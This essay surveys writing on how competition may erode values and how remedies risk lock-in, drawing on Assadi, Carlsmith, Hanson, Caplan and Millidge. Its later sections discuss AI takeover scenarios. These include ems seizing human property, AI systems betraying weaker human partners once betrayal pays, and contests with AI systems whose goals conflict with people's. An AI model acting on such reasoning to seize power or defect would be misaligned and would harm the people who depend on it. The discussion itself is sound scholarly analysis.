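# Stopping competition from eroding values without locking in bad ones

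## Two dangers: values worn away by competition and values frozen in place

Value erosion is a permanent and drastic loss of what makes the future valuable, caused by competition. States, firms or AI systems that give up something worthwhile to compete better tend to gain ground on those that keep it. If the competition lasts long enough, what they gave up may disappear entirely, even though nobody wanted to lose it. Writers on the long-run future have proposed several ways to prevent this, including a world government, binding treaties and institutions that AI systems would enforce. Most of these proposals risk lock-in, because an arrangement strong enough to hold back competition may also make one generation's mistakes permanent. Nearly all of this literature is recent, and much of it is speculative.

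The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion". In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) began with the worry that developers racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety, then extended it to any human value that trades off against competitive performance. Intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice such values. His present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) illustrated this with talking points that Mark Zuckerberg had prepared for Congress, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A country that accepts this argument tolerates a more concentrated domestic market in order to compete with a foreign rival.

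People grew richer and freer over the last two centuries while nations and firms competed hard, which seems to count against Dafoe's view. He replies that life did not obviously improve after earlier technological revolutions, and that the industrial one may have been special. Machines made human labour more productive, and states came to need educated, willing citizens. AI that replaces labour could end that need. If he is right, these gains depended on ordinary people being useful to the powerful, so they are weak evidence about a world in which ordinary people are no longer useful.

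### The spread of farming

Value erosion is bad by definition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi introduced a neutral term, "evolutionary future", for a future in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still be good, and it counts as value erosion only if it falls dramatically short of what was possible. Assadi's definition excludes compromises that satisfy nobody completely but that the dominant actors would have accepted as a bargain, as well as competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election.

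His historical example is agriculture. Farming feeds more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger, and when growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by agriculture. Yet early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers (Assadi cites the anthropologists Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert). Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because no one was ever able to choose between farming and foraging for humanity as a whole.

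The example is uncomfortable because refusing to farm did not help. A band that kept foraging on principle could do so only until farmers wanted its land. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described the general mechanism, in which a group with an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the others, and they either adopt the new practice or lose their resources to that group.

Early farmers left no written accounts of their lives, and Assadi allowed in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, that farming might have been the better life after all. If so, the change turned out well even though nobody chose it. But he also stressed that the test is what people would have chosen beforehand. People who end up in a competitive world will probably think it a reasonable one, since competition favours those who do. Farming itself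 may have had this effect. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) suggests that denser settlement favoured hierarchical politics and probably moved people from egalitarian values towards an acceptance of hierarchy. The views of farmers a few thousand years into the process would have been poor evidence of what their foraging ancestors wanted.

### Digital minds that lose what does not pay

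Assadi describes two ways competition could have lasting effects. If technology eventually stops advancing, whatever practices are advantageous at that point may stay dominant indefinitely, because no later revolution would displace them. Competition may also change what decision-makers value, so that even if they later gain full control of events, they will choose according to their altered preferences.

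Digital minds illustrate how competition could change values. Suppose that most work and most decisions pass to minds running on computers. Their owners can copy them and may be able to edit them directly, so a generation could be very short. The minds best at their jobs would spread, and these would have more focus, more commitment to work, and perhaps more fear of performing badly. Traits that use resources without helping with the work would disappear, as whales and dolphins lost their feet. An interest in music might be one of them. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consciousness disappears because it does not help with the work, and a busy economy carries on with nobody to experience it. It is unknown whether consciousness is such a trait.

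Present-day life does not look much like this. Assadi grants that many uncompetitive practices flourish. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. He gives two reasons why this may be temporary. First, incomes are far above subsistence only because economies have grown faster than populations, which cannot continue forever if a fixed stock of resources yields a limited amount of wealth. Second, technology has changed so quickly that competition has had no time to select the institutions suited to any one stage of it. The first argument depends on continued population growth, which Assadi treats as an open question for humans. Such growth is much easier to imagine for minds that anyone can copy.

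### Two definitions of lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), used "lock-in" for the point at which key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead say that a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out and much less afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours, so a future can be locked in without anyone in it knowing.

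The two definitions differ in cases like that of an immortal dictator who could liberalise tomorrow but never will. Ord's wording leaves open for whom change must be almost impossible. It may be almost impossible for the subjects, but it isn't for the ruler. The question is even harder for AI systems whose designers built them to dislike certain changes. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids it by defining lock-in only by how probable a change is. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers that approach in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), because he thinks rulers who could change course but won't are among the central cases the term should cover.

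The main drawback of the probabilistic definition, as its proponents acknowledge, is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to impose somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and would still listen to arguments. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp threshold for "notable" uncertainty, so there is no clear boundary between lock-in and ordinary dependence on history. The probabilistic definition is still the more usable of the two, but anyone who judges a remedy by it has to ask separately whether the people living under that remedy could still discover and correct an error.

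Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition, since it settles almost everything about humanity's future at once. Competition itself can also be locked in, although the result looks like the opposite of a frozen society. This would happen if independent groups sent waves of space colonists in different directions and global coordination became permanently infeasible. Dafoe's account of value erosion ends with countries, companies or AI systems locking in bad values. One danger can therefore lead to the other, so they are not opposite ends of a scale.

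Lock-in is not always bad. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that people might want to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from being locked in later. They think the most promising institutions are those that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Few institutions of any kind have yet lasted for the very long periods they have in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could change that by preserving values without loss and enforcing them without relying on human successors.

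### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. It would be one form of what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. Strong multilateral coordination would leave the powers separate but let them hold one another to an agreement, as countries did when they limited the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. A strong defensive advantage removes the need to agree, because a group that can defend itself easily enough can ignore its competitors and survive. Foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean had such an advantage for as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them.

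None of the conditions guarantees success. A world government might never use its power for this purpose, or might not last: one that broke up after a million years would have covered only a small part of the time for which Earth can support life. What Assadi claims is that without any of the three, an evolutionary future follows. That gives a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

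Assadi gives no numbers of his own, but as an illustration, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 multiply to 0.245, or about 0.25. This product is a minimum because it leaves out every world in which one of the conditions holds but does not have its intended effect. It also assumes that humanity survives long enough for the question to arise, so Assadi multiplies it by one minus the probability that extinction or a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI comes first. With an illustrative 20% for those disasters, 0.245 becomes 0.196, or about 0.20.

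Each factor has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions have failed. States that could not agree on a common government may well be the same states that cannot keep a treaty, and if that raises the middle factor from 0.7 to 0.85, the product before the correction for extinction rises to about 0.30. To get the bound down to 5% before that correction, someone equally confident at each step would have to think each condition about 63% likely to hold even after the earlier ones have failed. None of those beliefs is extreme on its own, but together they amount to 95% confidence that at least one condition will hold, and Assadi argues that few people have grounds for that.

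### Whether anything else could prevent it

The bound depends on the premise that nothing outside the three conditions would work. In the paper, Assadi writes that it is difficult to see how else an evolutionary future could be prevented. On the podcast Hear This Idea, he said flatly that there would be no other way.

One candidate is the strategy-stealing assumption, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). It holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy a competitor uses. A utilitarian and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally used them. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children, for example, supply the values that direct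 the guard's labour. In the same way, the digital minds above might lose every trait that earns no money while their owners kept a love of music and spent the earnings on it. Selection among workers would then not change the owners' values, even without a world government, treaty or fortress.

Carlsmith doubts that the assumption always holds. Agents that value expansion for its own sake might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, and agents with another use for the galaxy would not copy them. Good agents may also be unable to copy some strategies, because they refuse to lie or have frail humans to protect. Even when copying works, it doesn't prevent waste. If every power matches the others' arsenals, each may keep its share of influence while all of them get an outcome none of them wanted. Strategy-stealing would therefore make the bound smaller, but it does not replace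 Assadi's conditions.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default. They list four conditions: no important technology is left to discover, people no longer die of old age, anyone can easily give AI systems any goal and have it last, and those systems compete equally well whatever their goals. They call the combination "not very unlikely". The last condition is close to strategy-stealing, however, and this route would prevent further erosion only by locking in the values the powerful happened to hold by then, after whatever competition had already done to them.

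The premise also depends on how an evolutionary future is defined, because competition might lead to a good outcome by luck. Assadi's paper defines an evolutionary future as one that people would not have chosen. Under that definition, the absence of all three conditions doesn't prove that a future is evolutionary, since people might have liked where competition happened to lead. In the interview, however, Assadi said that his real focus is whether choice is possible. On that reading, a future that nobody had the power to choose is evolutionary even if it turns out well. This makes the bound much safer, but it then measures a loss of control and not necessarily a loss of value.

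Assadi's later work with MacAskill, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), is more hopeful about control. They find it hard to believe that evolutionary forces could make a single sort of society inevitable, since future people will probably understand those forces and be able to coordinate against them. This is a reason to assign a lower probability to coordination failing, not a fourth condition.

The premise is best read as a strong presumption, so the bound can be multiplied by the probability that the premise holds. If an evolutionary future is 80% likely when all three conditions fail (again an illustrative figure), the bound of 0.20 above falls to about 0.16.

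### What stops competition may stop correction

Assadi's three conditions appear in nearly the same form in Forethought's list of developments that could fix the course of the future for a very long time. The list includes a single dominant power or world government, treaties that AGI enforces between countries, and a lasting advantage of defence over attack. The two overlap because rivals threaten what a society values, but also show it better ways of living and put it at a disadvantage if it refuses to learn. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that the elites of a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to compare with their own, and could let their society stagnate without falling behind anyone. In Caplan's account, which *AGI and Lock-in* cites, seeing richer and happier societies abroad helped to destroy Soviet party members' faith in their own system.

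Treaties and strong defences can freeze values in place even without a single ruler. A treaty enforced by AGI could hold its signatories to whatever they believed when they signed it. Defences that protect a harmless minority from conquest protect a tyranny just as well. If star systems turn out to be easy to defend, whoever claims them first could hold them indefinitely.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the tradeoff with an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of the future by 5% at every later time. If a surviving world without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. If the extinction risk were 10%, the expected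 value without the government would be only 90, so forming it would be better.

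## Which kinds of competition a remedy has to stop

Some harmful competition could end by agreement, without a world government. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates two kinds of competitive loss that he thinks people too often conflate. In negative-sum competition, every participant ends up worse off than under some available alternative, so all of them have a reason to accept a deal. The other kind arises when good values put agents at a disadvantage. Agents with worse values then gain ground even if nobody wastes anything, and they have no reason to want the competition to stop. A treaty that ends an arms race may not prevent this second kind of loss.

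### A race that nobody wants

One of Carlsmith's main examples comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models settlers who spread from star to star. Each colony builds up resources and then launches "seeds" to found new colonies. Unclaimed stars go to whoever arrives first, because Hanson finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Settlers therefore gain speed by burning resources they could otherwise have lived on.

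An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Civilizations A and B can both reach the same 100 units of resources. If both expand slowly, they take 50 each and waste nothing. If only one races, it claims 90 units and uses up 30 of them to expand faster. If both race, each claims 50 and uses up 25. The table shows what each has left.

| | B expands slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A expands slowly | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 60 |
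| A races | A 60, B 10 | A 25, B 25 |

A has more left if it races, whether B goes slowly (60 instead of 50) or races too (25 instead of 10). The same is true for B, so both race, and each finishes with half of what it would have had if both had gone slowly. Both would sign an agreement to go slowly if each could rely on the other to keep it. Securing that trust is a hard practical problem, but not a conflict of values. Carlsmith is hopeful about such cases because no one favours the waste and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

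Suppose that B wants only to expand, and counts every unit it burns for speed as a gain. Mutual restraint would double A's resources but give B nothing, while mutual racing gives B 25. A could propose a border instead, but B would respect the border only while B stood to lose more than it gained by crossing. In the talk, Carlsmith called such agents "locusts", then told his audience that he regretted using a word that suggests a pest, and tried "power maximizer" instead.

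### How racing changes the racers

Hanson's settlers need not start out as power-maximizers, because in his model the race produces them. Hanson assumes that settlers' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the expansion goes on for a long time. Suppose that colonies at the leading edge could keep pace and still multiply. Some of them could then spend less time growing at each star and pull ahead without dying out, and they would form the new leading edge. This process ends only when there is no slack left to trade for speed. The leading settlers follow whatever strategy solves

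maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

where x is the distance from one colony to the next, T is the time between one generation of colonies and the next, and G is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. At the maximum, G typically equals 1. A colony may launch an enormous number of seeds, but on average only one survives to found another colony.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling into charcoal and ash. By then the settlers at the front mainly value whatever keeps them there, and those who fall behind want to catch up more than they want to build a lasting civilization. The race he describes therefore contains both of Carlsmith's kinds of loss. The first settlers might gladly agree to go slowly, but their distant descendants at the frontier would not, so an agreement would have to come early. Hanson (2008) similarly argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple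 Frontier* that whether future settlers plunder their surroundings or barely disturb them depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

How far selection gets also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper from the former Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, contrasts Hanson's many short hops with settlement by a few very long journeys, which would give selection far fewer generations to act on. Competition within a civilization might still push it towards a different strategy.

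### Two problems under one name

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is an influential statement of the fear that competition destroys what people value. Alexander uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a symbol of competition that nobody controls. In his examples, which range from arms races to cancer, values erode because competitors give up something valuable to get ahead, then end up in much the same relative positions without it.

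Carlsmith calls the essay a classic but thinks it does not adequately distinguish the two kinds of loss. Alexander's examples show why the distinction matters. Countries that arm against one another would all prefer to spend the money on something else. In another example, rats on a crowded island compete for food, and a sect that gives up making art outbreeds the rest until no rat makes any. If the sect's members miss the art, every rat could gain from a limit on births. If they never cared about art, they have lost nothing and would have much less reason to accept the limit.

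Alexander's single remedy for all of these kinds of competition is "a Gardener over the entire universe", a supreme power that works for human values, and he thinks nothing else can save them. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith identifies this Gardener with Bostrom's singleton. He also notes that Alexander had described a choice between such traps and the risk of another Stalin, and seems in the end to accept much of that risk. But countries in an arms race do not need a Gardener if they can find a way to bind themselves, so the argument for a permanent supreme power has to rest mainly on rivals who would refuse any deal.

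### The strategy-stealing assumption

How dangerous those rivals are depends on whether others can match them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers contests between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. Carlsmith's utilitarian and paperclip maximizer are the simplest example, since they differ only in what they finally do with their resources.

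*Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, by the researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the idea a mathematical basis. In a symmetric unit-sum game, players compete for shares of a fixed total under rules that treat them alike. Suppose a coalition contains three-quarters of the players. It can split into three teams, each as large as the opposition, and have every team copy the opposition's strategy. By symmetry, each of the four groups can expect a quarter of the total, so the coalition can expect three-quarters.

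Minorities have no such guarantee. Suppose the players in a game each pick one of 100 actions, and those who pick the most popular action share the total payoff. A majority coalition can secretly choose one action at random. Players outside it have a 1% chance of guessing correctly, and together they can expect at most 1% of the total. Secretly agreeing on an action of their own would not help them, because the majority's action would still be the most popular. If agents with good values are a minority, imitation may not be enough.

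### Where copying fails

Moral constraints, such as a refusal to lie, are one handicap for good agents. Even where no rule forbids the winning strategy, it may involve so much suffering or tyranny that using it would ruin what they were competing for. Carlsmith thinks a harsher system might still do better than free societies, because their success against dictatorships, which people sometimes cite as a counterargument, covers only a hundred years.

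Some strategies do harm by risking disaster, and an agent that finds more outcomes tolerable is easier to threaten. For example, two equally strong powers might each have a 30% chance of winning a war, with a 40% chance that the war destroys everything. Both value their own victory at 100 and destruction at 0, but the moderate power values its rival's victory at 50 and the fanatical power values it at 0. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 45 to the moderate power, so it does better to surrender and get 50. Fighting is worth 30 to the fanatical power and surrendering is worth 0, so it fights. The moderate power therefore surrenders to a rival no stronger than itself. Taylor's result does not apply here, because the total is not fixed when both sides can lose.

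Protecting frail humans also takes resources, since they need air, food and mild temperatures. So does preventing value drift, a gradual change in what an agent or its successors want. An agent that tries to prevent drift has to test its successors and avoid making copies or redesigns that it cannot check. A rival that accepts whatever its descendants turn out to want can skip these precautions and experiment freely. Error-correcting codes could stop digital minds from changing by accident, but they don't help judge a deliberate redesign.

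Some values may also spread more easily through persuasion than others. Carlsmith suspects, too, that careless agents may outpace careful ones, even when the careless ones make mistakes by their own standards. Someone who never asks whether a profitable strategy causes suffering can act sooner than someone who stops to find out. In a race to launch the first space probes, anyone who waited to think would be at a disadvantage.

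In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, argued that an AI that defers to people may take on their mistakes, and that people cannot copy a strategy that is too complex for them to understand. Christiano replied that such an AI should follow what its users would want on reflection. But he added that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because doing so seemed a good idea at the time.

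Carlsmith admits that he chooses the rival in each case, so he can always imagine one without whatever weakness good agents have. Real competitors may have taboos and dependants too, and most would want something besides power. For example, a paperclip maximizer that is willing to lie doesn't value lying for its own sake, and it might accept a settlement that gave it as many paperclips as it expected to win by fighting. Good agents would get a smaller share under that settlement, but they would still get something. Power-maximizers worry Carlsmith most because they want the contest itself.

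### What a small handicap does over time

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson suggests that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others". Even a slight handicap can have this effect if it persists. Take two groups that start out equal and grow at continuous rates of 2.0% and 1.9% per period. After t periods, the slower group's share of the total is

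1 / (1 + e^(0.001t))

where 0.001 is the difference between the two growth rates. After 1,000 periods the slower group has about 27% of the total, and after 5,000 it has less than 1%. It has not shrunk. By period 1,000 it is about 180 million times its original size, but the other group has grown even more.

The slower group loses what it has only if the faster group can use its greater size to take it, and a secure border would prevent that. The slower group's share would also stop shrinking if growth ended. Growth at 2.0% for 5,000 periods would multiply the faster group by about 10^43, which a fixed stock of resources probably couldn't support. If growth stopped once the faster group had multiplied by 10^20, after about 2,300 periods, the slower group would keep about 9% of the total. The slower group might also avoid the decline by copying whatever made the other group faster.

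In a race to colonize space, the competitive disadvantage of keeping good values could be tiny. A civilization that wants happy lives could send out probes built for speed that also carry an instruction to build something worthwhile once the frontier has moved on. If the extra information slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Cosmic expansion also limits how long the race can last, because it carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. This argument is much weaker if winning requires burning most of every galaxy on the way, because little would be left for happy lives.

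Carlsmith does not claim to know whether the physics of space favours defenders. One commenter on his talk thought it about 80% likely that it does, and estimated that leaving power-maximizers alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. The second estimate depends heavily on the first, for which the commenter gave little evidence.

### How much control each kind calls for

To end a race that nobody wants, the racers need commitments they can trust. These can be narrow, covering only the number of weapons or the speed of settlement, and the parties can go on disagreeing about everything else. Several of the handicaps above also have limited remedies that don't require control over what anyone values. If everyone had to obey a ban on some cruel strategy, good agents would no longer suffer for refusing to use it, and a secure border could protect vulnerable dependants.

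Power-maximizers require stronger measures. Carlsmith says someone must either prevent them from coming into existence or stop them from growing strong enough to matter. That could mean banning the creation of agents with such values, or limiting reproduction, economic growth, technological progress, military power or space settlement. The authority would also have to police itself, because factions within it could come to value power for its own sake. And if an agent with few resources could destroy everything, for instance by setting off vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of the physical state of space itself), the authority would have to police everywhere.

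Carlsmith finds this frightening. He compares it to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority that suppresses newcomers before they grow strong may become totalitarian, or it may behave like a guild or a monopoly and end discovery and experiment. People who favour such control tend to picture the best version of it, but they may get a worse one. In the earlier essay, Carlsmith recalls that attempts to plan an economy or design a perfect city have often gone wrong, and that much of the case for individual rights and checks and balances comes from that history.

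He still concludes that the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal, at least when it involves power-maximizers. He is unsure how bad a world of power-maximizers would be, but thinks the chance that it would be terrible is too high to let it happen. People might want some of the same controls for other reasons, such as preventing the creation of sadistic agents or the spread of technologies that could destroy civilization.

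A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested permitting every value system except the power-maximizing one. Carlsmith agreed that this ban would help if the other handicaps turned out not to matter much. It would interfere far less than general control over values, but somebody would have to decide whom it covered. Another questioner pointed out that the first power-maximizers will probably be only partly power-maximizing. Many people and firms already value power to some degree for its own sake, so an authority could use a loosely defined ban against any rival it disliked.

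### Four questions for every remedy

The two kinds of loss call for different remedies, and a remedy for either may cause lock-in. Each proposal therefore has to answer four questions:

1. Does it stop races that nobody wants? It must give each party good reason to believe that the others will keep to the bargain.
2. Does it stop power-maximizers? A remedy that works only by consent will fail here, unless the others can defend themselves or prevent such agents from arising.
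3. What does it freeze, and who holds power under it? A limit on weapons may leave almost everything else open, whereas a power to decide which agents may exist could settle the values of the whole future.
4. Can people correct it or end it? If they can end it easily, it may lapse just when a power-maximizer is gaining ground. If they cannot end it at all, its founders' mistakes become permanent.

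## Letting competition run

Any remedy for value erosion has to do better than letting competition run. Hanson is the best-known defender of letting it run, even though his own model of a race to the stars ends with settlers burning almost everything they reach. He opposes giving one generation the power to dictate the values of later ones, and he makes related objections to world government and to a long reflection. He still hopes that property rights and the rule of law will survive.

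### Why Hanson would leave descendants free

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that descendants have always changed their priorities and won their conflicts with their ancestors, who made great sacrifices for them anyway. Preventing this would require "unprecedented powers over descendants". In a 2012 comment on the paper "Intelligence Explosion", he wrote that it hardly matters whether those descendants are machines or "biological meat". Parents have long tried to pass on their values, with modest success.

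Hanson's fullest statement about AI is *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He uses "genes" for anything that shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, including culture. Developers are now giving AI systems tendencies towards laughter, love, law and liberty, and those systems will help build their successors, so in his sense they will carry human genes forward. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, however strange, so Hanson concludes that fighting AI because it is strange would be a "huge evolutionary mistake". He compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

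Natural selection is a poor guide to what people should want, and people who use contraception already act against what it favours. The claim about inheritance matters more. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that AI systems will fit into a human economy to the conclusion that they will have human-like values.

Hanson also says his readers are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix everyone's values. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have their own values, and that beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad nobody had prevented them from existing. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks would approve, on reflection, of what came later. If someone could have argued Aristotle out of his defence of slavery, then abolishing it was progress by his own standards. Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with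 how values changed.

Hanson's strongest argument is that the reasons given for fearing AI apply to our human descendants too. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* responds to a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training reveals little about what an AI will eventually want, and that joyful minds are rare among possible minds. If they are right, Hanson says, any descendants changed by selection or training would be equally worthless, including human ones. He thinks joy is probably common among minds. A commenter replied that engines are also rare among possible arrangements of iron, and that engineers can still improve an engine, but random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. This answers Hanson where people change their successors deliberately and with understanding, but it doesn't explain why thousands of years of undesigned cultural change left so much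 that people still value.

Hanson worries about too little competition as well. He thinks human cultures used to be adaptive because they varied widely and faced strong selection, but that they now drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let capitalism select among AI cultures, even though they resist letting it control more of human life. People could block this selection by giving AI systems too many protections or by forcing them to follow human culture. A commenter asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive when the obvious adaptation is to do without people. Hanson has a point that values can decay without competition, so ending competition would not be enough to preserve them. But "adaptive" only means good at spreading, and it is still in dispute whether the cultures that spread best would have any value.

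### The world of *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a competitive future in unusual detail. An "em" is a computer emulation of a human brain that behaves as the original person would. Hanson assumed that ems would arrive before AI that could replace human workers. Alexander doubted this in *Book Review* (2016), and AI progress since then has supported his doubt. The scenario is still a useful test because its workers start out with every human trait.

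Anyone who owns the hardware can copy an em, so wages fall to the cost of running one. Most ems descend from a few very productive people. In Alexander's example, an employer sends one em on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of leisure, yet 99.9% of the ems are at work. The em economy doubles about once a month, and the era lasts a year or two, during which fast ems experience thousands of years.

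Hanson expects this world to contain much that he values, and he doesn't consider it a dystopia. Ems would never have to be hungry or ill, and most would enjoy their work. He advises readers who dislike the prospect to look at it first from the ems' point of view. But the ems' approval, like that of the first farmers' descendants, would be weak evidence that their world is good, because competition would have selected for it.

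Alexander admits that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to happy people who work eighteen hours a day. He objects anyway, because people value more than the comfort and employment that the citizens of *Brave New World* also had. He fears that ems are an early stage of something worse, and illustrates this with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders. Eventually the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials to other such companies. Each step is profitable, but the economy ends up growing without benefiting anyone. Ems could reach a similar point if employers gave them permanent stimulants and took control of the reward centres in their brains.

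In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says Alexander underestimates how useful human traits are. He argues that breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form working relationships. These traits evolved because they helped in earlier competitions, so he expects employers to repurpose them instead of starting again. He adds that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who writes long essays in his spare time, is the kind of worker an em economy would copy.

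This is a good reason to expect early ems to be recognisably human. But it protects a trait only until someone finds a more efficient way to do the same job, and copying makes the search very profitable. One of Hanson's readers noted that an em doing the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances. Alexander's fear is about the long term, so the reply doesn't answer most of it.

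### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan raises a different objection to the scenario in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He asks why employers who can choose whom to copy wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, who work constantly and never complain. In a follow-up, Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and that threats of pain improve only routine physical work. Caplan replies in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that this evidence comes from workers who could quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. Slave-owners who misjudge what their workers can do waste effort on punishments, but an employer of a thousand copies would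 know precisely what each could achieve. Caplan concedes that the Soviet programme is a single case. Still, we can learn little from Hanson's evidence about workers whose employer can delete them.

Caplan nevertheless hopes that the age of em comes. He counts only biological humans as his descendants, and they would own most of the em economy and live in luxury while docile machines worked for them. Alexander expects similar workers and is horrified. The two disagree about whether the lives of ems matter, and economics can't settle that.

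Human owners might not keep their luxury for long. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. If about 100 generations pass in a calendar year, the chance that it happens within the year is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

The 0.5% is an assumption, and Caplan thinks docile ems would pose no serious threat. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" that ems would respect human property, which is different from telling people not to worry.

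### When competition produces cooperation

Unlike ems, which would at least start with human minds, other AI systems would have to get any human-like values from their training or develop them among themselves. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025 that competition itself might produce such values.

Millidge began with plankton, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without one superior species replacing all the others. When one type becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. He said human values also came out of harsh competition. Cooperation spreads because people who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone. It also attracts cheats, so groups that last need ways to punish them, and he thinks anger and envy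 evolved partly for that purpose. Societies then turn successful habits into rules and ideals they can teach, such as honour, justice and eventually liberalism. On this account, the absence of competition does not protect values, because creatures free of pressure mostly drift into oddities that nobody would prize.

The mechanism works only under certain conditions. Millidge named six, and was candid about how AI systems might fail to meet them.

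| Condition | What it contributes | What could change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one agent | One system could become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from cooperation | Agents have a reason to deal with one another | Systems with a single goal each, such as paperclips or staples, have less to trade |
| Cheating that agents can police | Many values exist to deter it | Systems that read one another's minds might not need those values |
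| Memory and reputation | Betrayal has later costs | AI systems would probably remember better than people do |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate | AI systems could exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | A powerful system could work out each time whether stealing pays |

A standard example from game theory shows why reputation and equal power both matter. Suppose two agents each get 3 from a round of cooperation and 1 from a round of conflict, while an agent that betrays a cooperating partner gets 5 in that round and conflict in every later one. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) and betrayal is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is better whenever δ is above one half. Now suppose one agent is so strong that conflict also gives it 3. Betrayal then leaves it 2 better off whatever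 the value of δ. Humans dealing with much more powerful AI systems would be the weaker party in this second game.

Several commenters accepted that AI systems might cooperate but doubted that this would preserve anything people care about. One distinguished friendship valued for its own sake from friendly behaviour that serves another purpose, and argued that people drop useful habits once they no longer need them, as a child stops asking for lifts after learning to drive. An AI that cooperated only because it was useful would betray its allies once betrayal served it better. Another commenter compared cooperating AIs to corporations, which build reputations and keep agreements, but thought a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third pointed to how humans have treated other species.

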